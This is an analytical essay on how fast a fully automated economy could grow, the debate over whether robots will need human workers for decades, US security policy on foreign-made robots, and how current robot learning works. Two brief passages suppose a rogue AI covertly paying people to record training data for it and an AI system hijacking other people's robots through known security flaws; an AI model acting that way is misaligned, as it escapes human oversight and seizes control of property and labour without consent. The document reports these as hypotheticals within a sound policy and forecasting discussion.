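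The last column allows for people consuming some of the output. Binder uses a standard economic model in which society weighs consumption now against more consumption later. The growth rate is then (*g* − *ρ*)/*η*, where *ρ* is the rate at which people discount the future and *η* measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value to them. If *ρ* is 0.1 and *η* is 1.5, a *g* of 0.59 gives a growth rate of about 0.33. Binder doesn't put much trust in any model of saving under such conditions. In the August essay he assumes that people reinvest half of all output, and gets a doubling every 20 months.

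The one-year figure is for an economy that runs its factories nearly all the time and reinvests almost everything it produces. With today's working hours and a good deal of consumption, Binder's method gives a doubling time of three years. That is still more than twice as fast as China or post-war Japan grew during their long booms, when output doubled about every seven years.

Some of the remaining assumptions make these figures too high. Binder measures capital at its depreciated value, but an old lathe may make as many parts as a new one. If so, equipping a new factory costs more than the tables indicate, and growth would be slower. Binder's agreement with Davidson and Hadshar is also weaker confirmation than it appears, because they credit him and a colleague with suggesting their factory-based estimate.

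### Getting there from today's economy

The von Neumann rate applies to an economy with the mix of industries that allows the fastest growth, which differs from today's mix. Machinery is 1.1% of US output but would be 17% in that economy, while construction would rise from 5% to 20%. Robots would account for only 1.4% and data centres for 0.5%. In the second part of *The AI Industrial Explosion*, Binder models the shift to this mix year by year, holding consumption at today's level so that nobody becomes poorer.

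He starts with a simplified case. Investors divert a share *s* of existing output into a fully automated sector, which reinvests everything it makes. If each dollar of yearly output requires *v* dollars of capital, the new sector matches the old economy after

ln(1 + *gv*/*s*)/*g* years.

Because *s* is inside the logarithm, it has surprisingly little effect on the time to the first doubling. Diverting 13% of output, about what the United States now invests in physical capital, gives a first doubling in about five years, while diverting 0.1% gives one in about twelve.

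The full model covers 71 industries. Binder uses the output of utilities, mainly electricity, as the best single measure of the economy's size, because everything needs energy and power stations are slow and expensive to add. Output of machinery and metals doubles within months. Utility output takes 4.3 years to double if factories run as they do now, or 2.4 years if they run at emergency levels. A realistic construction delay raises the 2.4 years to about four. Later doublings come faster. If people save half of all output and new capital takes six months to enter service, the first doubling takes 4.3 years and the next takes 2.3.

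Tearing down offices and shops for their materials would gain a few months at most, since people still need most of those buildings and the rest are of little use to industry. Saving more than about 70% of output wouldn't help, because the machinery and construction industries can't expand any faster.

The number of robots would grow from almost none to tens of millions in the first few years, and to hundreds of millions by the eighth year with emergency running. This timeline starts at full automation and leaves out the time investors would take to react and builders would take to learn the new methods. But firms would probably have built many robots and automated factories before full automation, which would shorten the transition.

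### Faster than a year

So far Binder has assumed that robots use the same methods as today's workers. Those methods suit an economy where labour is expensive, and he expects considerably faster growth once producers choose methods that suit cheap labour. Some savings are straightforward, since an automated mining company doesn't need offices, canteens, a payroll department or drivers' cabs. Removing such things and cutting construction times to the shortest yet demonstrated gives a growth rate of 0.88, even with delays included.

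Other savings come from older technology. Since 1947 US industry has replaced workers with machinery, which raised output per worker but also the capital needed per tonne of steel. If labour had been free, the von Neumann rate would have fallen by more than half between 1947 and 2017. For goods that have changed little, such as aluminium, Binder's model therefore uses the cheapest method from any of five years in that period. It also allows cheaper equipment that wears out sooner, since a machine that lasts 30 years is a poor investment when the economy doubles every year.

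With all these changes, his central range for the growth rate is 1 to 2 a year, or a doubling every four to eight months. The change for offices is the most convincing. The limits on how far engineers could cut the cost of each kind of equipment are estimates by the AI model Claude, not measurements, and it is hard to know whether a factory could combine 1947 smelting with 2017 electronics.

Energy would then become the main constraint. The fourth part of *The AI Industrial Explosion* uses the energy payback time, which is how long a power source takes to produce the energy needed to build it. An economy can't grow faster than 1 divided by that time. Binder estimates that the payback time for present solar plants is about 1.6 years, counting the whole supply chain. An economy without offices could grow at 1.15 a year on today's mix of fuels, before accounting for delays, but at only 0.48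 a year on solar power.

One reader of the 2025 forum version of *The Industrial Explosion* had already objected that energy payback would slow the doublings, and another replied that duckweed, a small water plant, doubles within days on sunlight alone. Binder doesn't think this example settles the question, because nothing like algae can generate electricity or carry it over long distances.

Binder instead designs a solar system that uses as little material as possible and lasts one year, compared with about 25 for present panels. Its very thin panels use perovskite, a light-absorbing material that manufacturers don't yet use at scale. With storage and a 1,000-kilometre power line, the system would generate as much energy as it took to build in about ten days. Including the factories and supply chain delays, Binder finds that it could double in about 16 days. The design also needs iodine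 and caesium, and reserves of these would run out after the world's power supply had doubled a few times, so engineers would have to find other sources or change the design.

Davidson and Hadshar reached a limit of days or weeks by comparison with animals. Binder's estimate gives that limit some engineering support, but the estimate covers only energy. Binder thinks vehicles, robots and chips might well expand more slowly because they need much longer supply chains, and he has no comparable calculation for them.

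### Possible and likely

Growth on this scale would also need demand for the output. Binder estimates that giving everyone in the world the living standard of a wealthy American would take more than ten times today's physical production, which is between three and four doublings. Past that point, ordinary demand for homes, food and cars might not be enough to keep factories doubling every year.

He argues that competition would push countries and investors to expand. If one of two equal countries reinvests everything and the other only half, the first has about twice the productive capacity after two years and can make far more weapons. If one country bans the robots, investors can build in another. Competition is a good reason to expect somebody to try to grow this fast, but it is weaker evidence that they would reinvest nearly everything for many years, since governments and owners may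 prefer to spend the proceeds or may agree on limits.

In *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?*, Moorhouse (2026) interviewed Binder about the series for Forethought. Vasco Grilo, who reposted the interview on an online forum, objected that Binder's analyses show that an industrial explosion is possible but "say very little about its likelihood". The objection is fair. Binder himself writes that people who expect slow growth may be right, but that they are implicitly predicting that full automation won't happen. He thinks a few remaining human tasks would be a limited obstacle and doubts that slow adoption would do more than delay the process, but neither judgement is based on the input-output tables.

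The calculation is more informative about whether automated industry could sustain itself than about how fast it would grow. An economy sustains itself if its growth rate is above zero. In the two-industry example, producing one machine a year ties up 1.2 machines, and that number could rise to almost 20 before output only just replaced what wore out. Similarly, even if Binder's central rate were several times too high, a fully automated economy would still have more than enough capacity to reproduce itself.

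The margin is that wide only if the automation is complete. A table with 400 industries can also hide a product that is unusually hard to expand, such as advanced chips. Binder counts buildings and equipment as capital, but he counts the skills of the people who run them only as wages. He replaces those wages with the cost of robots and computing, assuming that the AI already has those skills.

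## The view that people will be needed for decades

Binder's growth rates assume full automation, and the sceptics mostly doubt that full automation is close. In his debate with Cotra, Lee put the chance of self-sufficient AI within 20 years at less than 10%. His median was 50 years, and he gave a 10 to 20% chance that it never happens. He doesn't rule out AI becoming intelligent enough within ten years, but he has doubts, mainly about the physical side. He says these come from an intuition he formed while reporting on self-driving cars and delivery robots, which spread more slowly than people expected.

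### From a prototype to millions of machines

About six years before the debate, Lee went to George Mason University to see Starship's delivery robots, wheeled boxes that carry lunch at four miles an hour. They worked well, and he wrote that they would probably soon be everywhere. They still aren't, and he can't say exactly why. He doesn't think the hardware needed any major breakthrough, but he suspects a mixture of reliability problems, maintenance work and low profits.

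The company has since grown to more than 3,000 robots and a total of 10 million deliveries, according to Starship Technologies' *Autonomous Delivery Moves Into the Mainstream* (2026), which puts each delivery at $3 to $4 cheaper than one by a human courier. If that saving is real, thin profits may no longer be the obstacle. But 3,000 robots is a small fleet for a company founded in 2014, and the robots still need help. The roboticist Rodney Brooks, in *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions*, counts at least three people per food delivery: one who loads the robot, the customer who unloads it and a remote operator who can take over. His count overstates the labour involved, because customers also have to take the food when a human courier brings it.

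Driverless taxis took even longer. In *Four Time Scales for Technology Development and Deployment* (August 2026), Brooks recalled a 1987 talk about a car that drove itself on a motorway near Munich. Waymo, the American market leader, had only about 4,000 cars by October 2026, according to Stumpf's *Waymo Plans To Have 20,000 Cars By The End Of 2027* (2026). Lee points out that Waymo's software already handled 99% of situations correctly ten years ago, but nobody could predict how long it would take to reach 99.99%.

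Driverless taxis were slow to become good enough, but Waymo's rapid growth since then is harder to reconcile with his view. UA.News' *Waymo opens robotaxi access to teens in six US cities* reports about 50,000 paid rides a week in May 2024 and more than 500,000 in 2026, so rides doubled roughly every seven months. Claims Journal (2026) reported in February that Waymo's co-chief executive, Tekedra Mawakana, predicted more than a million a week by the end of the year.

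Cotra asked Lee whether forecasters should extrapolate the production trend if robots with adequate bodies existed and output doubled every year. Lee agreed that manufacturing costs would then be fairly predictable. He expects 10 to 20 years between the first adequate humanoid and 100 million or a billion cheap, repairable ones. Most of his 50-year median forecast, 30 to 40 years, is therefore for developing the prototype and overcoming all the other obstacles rather than for scaling up manufacturing.

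Brooks is more pessimistic about factories. He thinks software typically takes 20 years or more to spread widely and hardware takes longer, while technologies that reshaped the whole economy, such as electricity in homes and container shipping, took over 50 years. But in *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01*, Brooks (2026) admits that he didn't foresee how quickly SpaceX would scale up its Falcon 9 rocket. Total launches rose from 46 to 582 in eight years, or about 38% a year, which he calls very high for complex hardware. If humanoid production started at 10,000 a year and grew at that rate, it would take about 14 years to build 2.5 million robots, compared with eight if production doubled annually. Six more years is a long delay for a ten-year forecast, but 14 years is still far less than 50.

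Brooks also doubts that robots will become dramatically cheaper. Wladawsky-Berger (2025) quotes him as saying that machines which move real loads might shrink enough to cut their price fourfold, but can't keep getting smaller and cheaper the way computer chips did. If costs halve with every three doublings of production, the middle case in the last section, robots would reach that limit after six doublings. But the limit covers only the savings from making machines smaller, and better manufacturing could reduce costs further.

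### Machines that wear out

Lee worries more about repair than about the purchase price. He imagines a prototype that costs a million dollars, runs for an hour or two on a charge and breaks after a few days. A human body can work for decades, and a cut finger heals by itself. He compares humanoid robots to artificial birds. Engineers can build aeroplanes that outperform birds in some ways, but they can't build a machine that flies as efficiently as a bird and lands on a branch. Matching the human body might require a completely different technology.

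Some robots already last a long time. Brooks reports that a Sawyer, a factory robot made by his former company, shut down in 2025 after 35,236 hours of operation, or about 17 years of 40-hour weeks. However, Sawyer didn't walk or have humanlike hands.

Individual robots also don't need to heal if other robots can repair them. Suppose a robot needs ten hours of repair work for every hundred hours it runs. The robots would then spend about a tenth of their working time on repairs, which is a lot but sustainable. The fleet would fail only if repairs and spare parts took more work than the robots could supply. Lee concedes that AI could get by with humanoids that broke down every week if it needed only a thousand of them, but he thinks it would need far more. Cotra thinks microscopic machines might replace robots. Lee accepts that sufficiently intelligent AI would probably find something that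 could, but he thinks it could take decades.

### The last 1% of the job

Lee expects factories to use simple robots alongside people rather than replace each worker with a humanoid. A robot bolted to the floor is cheaper and easier to repair than a humanoid, and it might do 90% of the task if a person brings it a box of parts. He expects firms to automate 95 to 99% of a job in this way, hire people for the rest and then expand the whole system. If AI hardware needs 30 million workers today, 99% automation would reduce that to 300,000. But if the amount of hardware then grew a hundredfold, it would need 30 million again.

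Waymo is an example of this pattern. According to Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026), about 70 remote assistants were on duty at any time for a fleet of 3,000 cars. Compared with one driver per car, that removes about 98% of the labour of driving. The assistants answer questions from the software, which can reject their advice, and they don't steer the cars. *Waymo just revealed a crucial statistic for scaling its technology*, from Lee's newsletter Understanding AI, treats the ratio of assistants to cars as central to Waymo's growth.

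Even this small amount of help can be hard to do without. During a power cut in San Francisco in December 2025, Waymo's cars encountered more than 7,000 dark traffic lights, and some sent requests for a person to confirm that it was safe to go. The requests piled up, and stationary cars blocked junctions. Waymo then updated the software to make the cars proceed more decisively, so some of the remaining human work may also disappear.

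The physical work is harder to remove. Brooks describes gig workers who earn around $20 for jobs such as closing a car door that a passenger left open. In *Waymo co-CEO insists its robotaxis aren’t eliminating human jobs* (Burleigh, 2026), Mawakana says that people still rotate the tyres and wire up the chargers. A remote assistant can't close a door, so Waymo needs somebody nearby in every city it serves.

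Lee expects the same difficulty throughout the AI hardware chain. Workers climb telephone poles to replace fibre-optic cables, squeeze through crawl spaces to connect them and deal with problems at particular mines. If a robot at a mine in Chile can do 99% of a job, somebody still has to be at that mine to do the rest. Suppose 10,000 remote sites each need one hour of human work a day. That adds up to 1,250 full-time jobs, but if the sites are too far apart to share staff, they need 10,000 people.

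Lee suggests that AI would need tens of millions of people, though he isn't sure of the number. Cotra considers it possible that a few thousand would be enough. Lee does think AI could direct people through cameras and earpieces a decade or more before robots could replace them all. Cotra's general-purpose robots could take over the scattered jobs only if they could do unfamiliar work with their hands, and she acknowledges that the last few jobs might require humanoids or something more exotic.

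### Learning to touch

In *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity*, Brooks argues that current training methods won't produce such robots. He co-founded the robot vacuum maker iRobot and has built humanoids since 1992. His September 2025 essay responds to companies that hope to repeat the success of chatbots by collecting a huge amount of data and training a model on it.

He argues that this approach worked for speech, images and text because engineers first put the data into a suitable form. Speech software, for example, cuts sound into overlapping slices of about 25 milliseconds and separates each into frequency bands before learning from it, using techniques that grew out of telephone engineering. Nobody has developed comparable ways to record, store and replay touch.

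Touch also carries a lot of information. The hairless skin of a human hand has about 17,000 pressure receptors, including about 1,000 at each fingertip, and muscles and tendons sense force as well. Tesla and Figure were training their humanoid robots on video of people doing tasks. Video shows where fingers move but not how hard they press. Brooks adds that most projects teach robots to pick each movement from what they sense at that moment, whereas people seem to follow a plan and adjust it by touch. There are also no jointed robot fingers yet that are strong and durable enough for real industrial use.

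One of Brooks's examples is a laboratory video in which a woman takes seven seconds to pick up and light a match. With her fingertips anaesthetised, she fumbles and takes four times as long, but still lights it. A robot four times slower than a person could still do about as much in a 168-hour week as the person does in 40 hours. The comparison favours the robot, because the woman could still feel forces in the rest of her hand and had learned the task with normal touch. Brooks says speed isn't his main objection, since he doesn't think current methods can teach robots these tasks at all.

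Other sensors might make up for poor touch. Collier, the debate's moderator, pointed out that self-driving cars supplement their cameras with radar and lidar, which measures distance with laser light. A robot hand could combine pressure sensors with infrared ones. When a reader of the essay made a similar point, Brooks replied that he objected only to relying on ordinary cameras, not to such solutions. His argument is therefore much narrower than the title of his essay.

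Researchers are also starting to collect the missing data, though these projects are at an early stage. Brooks describes a device from MIT that attaches a touch-sensitive robot hand to a person's glove. The person's movements control the robot's fingers, and the device records what the fingers touch. In June 2026 Jack Clark's newsletter *Import AI* discussed Tactus, a glove that records touch and hand position. Clark imagined a rogue AI paying people to wear such gloves while they did physical work for it, so that the work also produced training data. If that worked, the people AI depended on would be helping to train their own replacements.

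Engineers could also change the task to suit a clumsy robot. Lee suggests that cheap, reliable humanoids with poor hands could do most jobs if people redesigned machines with bigger knobs. Shippers already choose packaging that suction cups in warehouses can grip without tearing it. Brooks himself expects special-purpose grippers to open up large markets. Parcels and new factories are much easier to redesign than an old cable in a crawl space, so redesign would probably greatly reduce the number of tasks that need people, but some would remain.

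In a January 2026 post, Brooks predicts that the dexterity of deployed robots will still be "pathetic compared to human hands" beyond 2036, though it may improve markedly before then. He concedes that one of his arguments, that learning may be the wrong approach, might not hold up. But he is confident that two others will hold for the next ten years, that companies are collecting the wrong data and that they are trying to learn the wrong thing. His July update keeps a 2018 prediction that dexterous hands will become generally available no earlier than 2030 and, he hopes, by 2040. That range overlaps with Cotra's ten years, so even Brooks's timetable for hands doesn't by itself support a 50-year wait.

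Some people who sell robots are cautious too. Brooks quotes the head of Weave Robotics, who compares today's humanoids to the Newton, Apple's failed hand-held computer. According to Longreads (2025), the chief strategy officer of Boston Dynamics said he wasn't sure his company believed in household humanoids in the foreseeable future. Both men have commercial reasons to be optimistic, so their doubts deserve some weight. But homes are messier than factories, and neither man predicted a delay of decades.

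### Knowledge that nobody wrote down

Even perfect robots would need to know what to do. Lee imagines that everyone in the semiconductor industry disappears, leaving the machines and textbooks behind. He thinks the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the chip plants, because so much of the work depends on tacit knowledge, which is what workers know but haven't written down. Thousands of people in Taiwan each know details such as which settings prevent a particular fault on a particular machine. Lee thinks other industries also depend on this kind of knowledge.

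This also makes him less sure that automating fabs would be hugely profitable. He suspects machines already do most of the routine work, and that companies keep people mainly for when something breaks. If so, the shortage limiting new American fabs may be of experience, which robots wouldn't supply. He adds that he doesn't know the industry well enough to hold a strong view.

Cotra replies that companies would have a strong incentive to train AI on what the Taiwanese workers do while they are still there, and that more capable AI might work out the rest by trial and error. Lee agrees that companies will push to automate the valuable tasks.

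His thought experiment is strongest against a sudden takeover, in which the experts vanish before anyone has recorded what they know. It is weaker against Cotra's forecast, which assumes years of automation alongside human workers. Those years would help only if the workers' skills were captured in data that AI could learn from, and the data might not show how to fix a fault that occurs once in five years. AI would then have to rediscover the fix, and it couldn't run experiments faster than the plant could process wafers.

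### What would change their minds

Lee would watch how many humanoids companies make, what the robots can do, and especially how much they cost and how easy they are to repair. A rapid increase in their number would suggest to him that he was wrong, even if the robots weren't very good. If employers could use humanoids in a growing share of existing jobs, he could imagine that share reaching 100% after a decade or so.

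Cotra wants graphs of how quickly robot hands are improving and how many humanoids companies are producing. She also wants a list of which tasks along the chain are done by people and which by machines. If her forecast is right, that list should show robots of some kind taking over more of the work within the next few years.

If specialised robots advanced quickly but companies built few humanoids, Cotra would count every task the robots took over as progress towards self-sufficiency. Lee would see the lack of humanoids as a sign that people were still essential.

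## The view that dependence on foreign robots is the pressing danger

Many US trade and security officials worry about who makes the robots that factories, armies and homes already use, and about who could cut off the supply or take control of the machines. These worries don't depend on whether Cotra or Lee is right. In June 2026 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told executives at a closed meeting that "robotic arms are coming" and that America had to produce them itself, according to a Politico account relayed in CNA's *US Commerce Secretary signals possible action on Chinese robots after review*. Members of both parties in Congress share the concern. The Washington Times (2026) reported that month on their bill to make security agencies review humanoid and four-legged robots from China and other countries.

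### The Commerce Department's findings

In September 2025 the Commerce Department opened an investigation into robot imports under Section 232, the US law that lets the president restrict imports found to threaten national security. Thompson Hine's *Department of Commerce Initiates Section 232 Investigation of Imports of Robotics* (2025) lists the department's questions, which included whether foreigners could control the supply chain or "weaponize" robots built abroad. The investigation also covered a lot of machinery not usually called robots, such as computer-controlled milling machines, stamping presses, laser cutters and industrial ovens.

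President Trump accepted the department's findings on 28 October 2026, in the White House's *Adjusting Imports of Robotics, Industrial Machinery, and Their Parts and Components* (2026), and ordered trade talks instead of immediate tariffs. The law firm Mayer Brown summarises the findings in *President Trump Issues Proclamation On Imports Of Robotics, Industrial Machinery* (2026). The United States imports most types of robots, machinery and components, and the department expects the value of those imports to keep rising. American factories make less of this equipment than the country uses, and too little for its security needs, yet they leave some of their capacity idle. This suggests that part of the problem is price or product range, which new factories alone wouldn't fix.

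The proclamation connects all this to weapons because robots and machine tools help build missiles, aircraft and ships. The Vanguard USA's *Trump picks trade talks over tariffs on robotics imports* notes the finding that defence firms rely on them to raise output quickly. Armies can also use robots directly for reconnaissance, evacuating casualties and clearing mines, according to The Hans India's *Trump orders talks on machinery imports*.

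The strongest argument for this view is that a country might need to raise output quickly. A missile maker that normally replaces 5% of its machines each year would have to buy 21 times as many as usual to double their number in a year. Imports that are adequate in peacetime could therefore fall far short in a war. Running existing machines for longer hours would help, but only to a limited extent.

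The department's headline figure, that robots and industrial machinery supported about $7.1 trillion of manufactured goods in 2024, is less informative. That is roughly the value of everything American factories ship in a year, so it reflects how widely they use such equipment rather than how much they would lose if imports stopped. US production of the equipment itself was worth about $86 billion.

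### Robots that someone else could command

The other official document concerns mobile robots. In July 2026 a group of agencies convened by the White House sent a security determination to the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which authorises equipment that uses radio. The FCC then put foreign-made "advanced robotic devices" on its Covered List. This keeps new models off the US market unless the Department of War exempts them. The category includes humanoids, robot dogs, warehouse robots and the heavier robot vacuum cleaners and lawnmowers.

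The agencies gave two reasons, which the FCC (2026) quotes. The first is that relying on foreign robots creates a supply chain that somebody could disrupt. The second is that because these robots have cameras, microphones and network connections, a hostile government could use them to spy on Americans or "remotely commandeer the robots". The agencies also argued, as quoted in Engadget's *The US is banning foreign-made humanoid robots and power inverters*, that the country needs a secure domestic industry to make advanced robots as manufacturing, infrastructure and the military grow more dependent on them.

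The agencies had some evidence that outsiders can take over robots. According to the National Law Review, the determination cites a flaw discovered in early 2026 that gave remote access to thousands of household robots (reportedly as many as 7,000), including their live camera feeds, sound and detailed room maps. The robots were in homes around the world, so it isn't clear how many were in the United States. An exploit from September 2025, publicly linked to robots from the Chinese maker Unitree, let an attacker seize one robot and use it to look for others nearby. The agencies feared that this could spread into a "humanoid botnet", a network of hijacked robots. A report from April 2025 described a possible pre-installed back door in foreign-made four-legged robots, giving access to their cameras and full control of them.

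Only the back door suggests that a manufacturer may have meant to keep control, and even there the wording is "potentially". The other two cases are evidence of careless security, which could also happen at an American manufacturer. They show that the danger doesn't depend on advanced AI or a hostile manufacturer, since an outsider who finds the flaw can use it. An AI system trying to take over other people's robots could also use the same weaknesses.

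### Who uses robots and who makes them

China installs far more industrial robots than any other country. The latest figures from the IFR are for 2025:

| Country | Industrial robots installed | Change from 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| China | 354,000 | +20% |
| United States | almost 38,500 | +12% |
| Japan | 36,219 | −19% |
| South Korea | 30,000 | −1% |
| Germany | under 25,000 | −8% |
| India | almost 10,500 | +15% |
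| Italy | about 7,800 | −11% |

China accounted for 59% of the world total and installed about nine robots for every one installed in the United States. In a single year it added the equivalent of 7% of all industrial robots in use worldwide. South Korea, though, uses the most robots relative to its workforce. It has about one for every ten manufacturing workers, according to CSET's *RFI Response*, a submission to the Commerce investigation from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology at Georgetown University.

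A country can use many robots without making them. CSET names four dominant makers of industrial arms: ABB of Switzerland, FANUC and Yaskawa of Japan, and the Chinese-owned KUKA of Germany. It cites an estimate that they control 75% of the world market, but that figure is probably out of date if measured by number of robots. Chinese suppliers installed 195,000 robots in China in 2025, nearly a third of the world total, not counting exports.

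China still buys many robots from foreign suppliers, which provided the other 159,000, about four times as many as the United States installed. Their sales in China also grew faster than those of Chinese firms, whose share of the home market fell from 57% to 55%.

China's position looks stronger in humanoids and robot dogs, the machines that most alarm Congress. CSET found at least twice as many Chinese as American firms developing humanoids. The Chinese firms include Unitree, UBTECH and Xiaomi, and the American ones include Tesla, Figure and Agility Robotics. The number of firms doesn't measure market share, however. Customers still buy so few humanoids that a few large orders could change any country's share considerably.

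### China's reasons

China has a domestic motive for this, because its population is ageing and employers expect to run short of workers. *China remains world's largest industrial robot market* (2026), from the state news agency Xinhua, reports the IFR's view that labour shortages will keep demand growing by 5 to 10% a year until 2029. The IFR's president credits a national robotics strategy that began ten years ago. The government's plan for 2026 to 2030 directs AI research towards physical uses, and its robotics strategy stresses modernising older industries and technological self-reliance.

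The purchases fit that account. Electronics factories installed the most robots in 2025, with 96,400. Among the three biggest buyers, installations grew fastest in the metal and machinery industry, rising 44% to 78,700. That industry makes equipment for the others, so this investment could help China make more of its own machines.

In earlier disputes over telecoms equipment and chips, Chinese officials accused Washington of stretching the idea of national security to hold back Chinese companies. Some Americans make a similar complaint about robots. Ghosh (2026), in *The Dominance of Chinese Humanoid Robotics and a Rare Bi-Partisan Congressional Bill*, argues that a proposed ban on federal purchases of Chinese humanoids is probably also meant to protect American industries that have fallen behind.

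The FCC's exemption process gives this complaint some support. Applicants must state how many people they will hire in the United States and how many square feet of factory they will add, according to the law firm Sidley's *FCC Adds All Foreign-Produced Advanced Robotic Devices to the Covered List* (2026). These numbers have nothing to do with hacking, but they do affect whether the country could make robots if imports stopped, so protecting industry and securing supply are hard to separate. Both governments say they want to rely less on each other, and each can cite the other's policy as a reason.

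### Why the growth question still matters

Officials can hold this view without any forecast about AI, but its urgency depends heavily on the forecasts. Suppose Binder is right that fully automated industry could double every year. If two countries grow at that rate and one starts nine times larger, it stays nine times larger while the absolute gap doubles every year. If the smaller country doubled every ten months instead, it would need about 16 years to catch up. Davidson and Hadshar's estimate of available sunlight leaves room for only about nine doublings of energy supply, so growth would probably reach physical limits before then.

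But robot installations are a poor measure of who would start ahead. In Binder's fastest-growing economy, machinery makes up a far larger share of output than robots do. A country that makes fewer machine tools than it uses would be in a worse position than one that merely imports its humanoid robots. On this reasoning, the Commerce Department, which looked at all machinery, came closer to the important question than the FCC did.

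If Lee is right and people remain necessary for decades, a lead in robots would give no such runaway advantage. Import dependence would be an ordinary industrial problem, like relying on foreign machine tools today. Companies would pay more or wait longer when supplies ran short, and governments could stockpile parts or subsidise a second supplier. Weapons production would still be at risk, and robots could still be hijacked, since neither danger depends on industry being able to expand itself.

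### Finished robots, parts and allies

The two dangers officials worry about would also do harm at very different speeds. An attacker who can command a robot can misuse it immediately, but an export ban would take much longer to do damage because the robots already installed would keep working. If 10% wore out each year and nobody replaced them, half would still be running after six and a half years. A ban on spare parts could stop the robots sooner.

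America depends mostly on its allies for fixed factory arms. According to TecnoAndroid's *Robot industriali, Trump li dichiara minaccia alla sicurezza USA*, companies including General Motors, Ford, Boeing and Lockheed Martin often buy from the four big foreign makers, and no American firm sells comparable heavy arms. Those makers are expanding their engineering and assembly in the United States. KUKA is harder to classify because its owner is Chinese. Yet the FCC's listing leaves out fixed arms, even though they do far more factory work than humanoids.

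Mobile robots are a more plausible source of dependence on China, but not in every market. Amazon reports that it has a million robots in its warehouses, and it has built up its own robot production, although it still uses some Japanese arms.

Moving final assembly to the United States wouldn't remove the dependence on foreign parts. CSET found that no country has a complete robot supply chain. It reports that Japan's Harmonic Drive Systems has 80% of the market for the precision gears it makes. German firms are especially strong in grippers, and many robot makers use batteries from CATL of China and cameras from Sony. Most of these suppliers also sell to car or aircraft makers, and may fill those larger orders first in a shortage.

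The FCC's rule counts parts only by their combined cost. A robot is domestic if it is made in the United States and American components make up more than 65% of its total component cost. A robot whose Japanese gearboxes make up 20% of that cost could still pass, but the factory couldn't build it without them. The gearboxes are equivalent to the "vitamin parts" in the NASA team's lunar factory.

The rule treats a Japanese gearbox and a Chinese one alike. That makes little sense as protection against Beijing cutting off supplies, but somewhat more as protection against a war in the Pacific, when a friendly supplier might be unable to ship anything. The government has already softened the rule by exempting robots from several companies, including some based in the European Union and Asia, according to Steptoe's *Robotics Proclamation Adds Urgency To FCC Conditional Approval Planning* (2026).

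Where a robot is made is an especially poor guide to its risk of being hijacked, which depends on who writes the software, who can send updates and how well the maker fixes flaws. Sidley points out that a robot designed abroad can still count as domestic if enough of its hardware is American. The Commerce Department's rule for internet-connected cars is more direct, because it depends on links to China or Russia.

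Reducing imports too quickly could also slow construction of the factories meant to replace them. When the investigation opened, the National Association of Manufacturers warned in *New Section 232 Investigation Could Stall Investments in U.S* that it could affect about half a trillion dollars of equipment and inputs. The FCC has already given Intel a one-year waiver to keep using and servicing certain foreign-made automated vehicles in its American chip factories.

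## What robots can do in factories now, and how long they last

Cotra mostly blames software for the limits of today's humanoids, while Lee worries more about their bodies. Roboticists can test whether software or the body is the limit by having a person control the robot remotely (teleoperation). If the person can do a job that the robot's own software can't, the body is good enough for that job and the software is the problem. If the person fails, the result is harder to interpret, because the person usually can't feel what the robot touches.

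On simple tasks, the evidence suggests that software, rather than hardware, limits robots. Tesla's Optimus humanoids served drinks at a company event in 2024, apparently with people controlling them. Understanding AI's *Why humanoid robots won’t catch up to human workers any time soon* (2026) concludes that the robots' hardware was good enough for bartending but their software wasn't.

*PhAIL* (Arkhangelskiy, 2026) compared four AI models with a human operator under controlled conditions. Each used the same robot arm, with a simple two-finger gripper, to move spoons, towels, scissors and batteries from one bin to another. The person supervising the AI runs didn't know which model was in control. The human operator averaged 10.5 seconds per item and the two best models about 77 seconds, with each lost item counted as 240 seconds. The supervisor had to trigger a safety stop in about 4% of those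 two models' runs.

The arm and gripper were the same throughout, so the whole sevenfold gap comes from the software. All four models learned from the same 13 hours of examples with default settings, so the gap may be smaller with newer models or more careful training.

### From camera images to movements

Most leading robot software consists of vision-language-action models. Google established the approach in 2023 with RT-2, as Understanding AI's *How Google taught LLMs to control robots and started a robotics boom* recounts. Google took a model that had already learned from text and pictures on the web and trained it to output robot movements. When researchers told the robot to move a Coke can to Taylor Swift, it picked up the can and moved it towards her photo, although she did not appear in its robot training data.

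Ai, Amin and colleagues (2026), in *π0.7*, describe a current example from the start-up Physical Intelligence. It works in a loop:

1. A planning model turns an instruction such as "clean the kitchen" into the next small step, such as opening the fridge door.
2. An image generator draws what the robot's cameras should see once that step is done.
3. The main model takes in recent camera images, the positions of the robot's joints, the instruction and the generated picture.
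4. A smaller network attached to the main model produces a short series of movements, called an action chunk. It starts from random numbers and refines them into a plausible motion.
5. The robot carries out some or all of the chunk, takes new pictures and starts again.

Training uses recordings of robots at work. It adjusts the model to maximise the average of

log π(*a* | *o*, *C*)

where *a* is the recorded action chunk, *o* is what the cameras and joints registered just before it, *C* is the instruction and other context, and π is the probability the model gives to that chunk. The model therefore learns to do whatever the robot in the recording did next, including its mistakes. To avoid this, Ai and colleagues label each recording with its speed, a quality score from 1 to 5 and any errors. Users can then ask the finished model for fast, high-quality, error-free work. These labels let the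 company train on failed attempts too.

Many of the recordings come from teleoperation, and learning to copy them is called imitation learning. This takes a lot of work, and Physical Intelligence needed 176 successful examples, about eight hours of data, to teach a robot to turn a sock inside out. A robot trained this way also tends to move only as fast as its teacher. Nordqvist (2026), in *AI system helps robots perform learned tasks up to 3.2 times faster*, reports that researchers at Georgia Tech largely removed that limit on some tasks.

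Robots can also improve by practising. Physical Intelligence used reinforcement learning to raise the success rate and speed of its π*0.6 model. Robots can practise in simulation without breaking anything, but what they learn there carries over to the real world better for moving around than for handling objects. *Where Autonomy Works* (Rivière and Denain, 2026) explains that a robot can be ten centimetres off when crossing a room but not when picking up a glass.

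Data is probably a tighter limit than computing power. According to Coefficient Giving, the largest models for handling objects use only about 1% of the computing power that goes into training frontier AI models in other fields. *Xiaomi-Robotics-1* (2026) describes a model trained on more than 100,000 hours of real-world recordings, which is a lot for robotics.

Recordings of people could be a cheaper source of training data. In tests by the robotics company LiberAI (2026), its models learned more from 10,000 hours of data from motion-tracking gloves than from 2 million hours of web video. If other laboratories confirm this, the data shortage could ease quickly, because people can wear such gloves during ordinary work.

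### Unfamiliar tasks

Cotra's forecast relies on robots that can do jobs nobody trained them for. Rivière and Denain assessed 14 kinds of task for Epoch AI in February 2026 and found little evidence that robots can do this. Most demonstrations showed a robot doing one task in the place where it had been trained. The main exceptions were folding laundry and tidying bedrooms, which Physical Intelligence's robots could do in homes they hadn't seen before.

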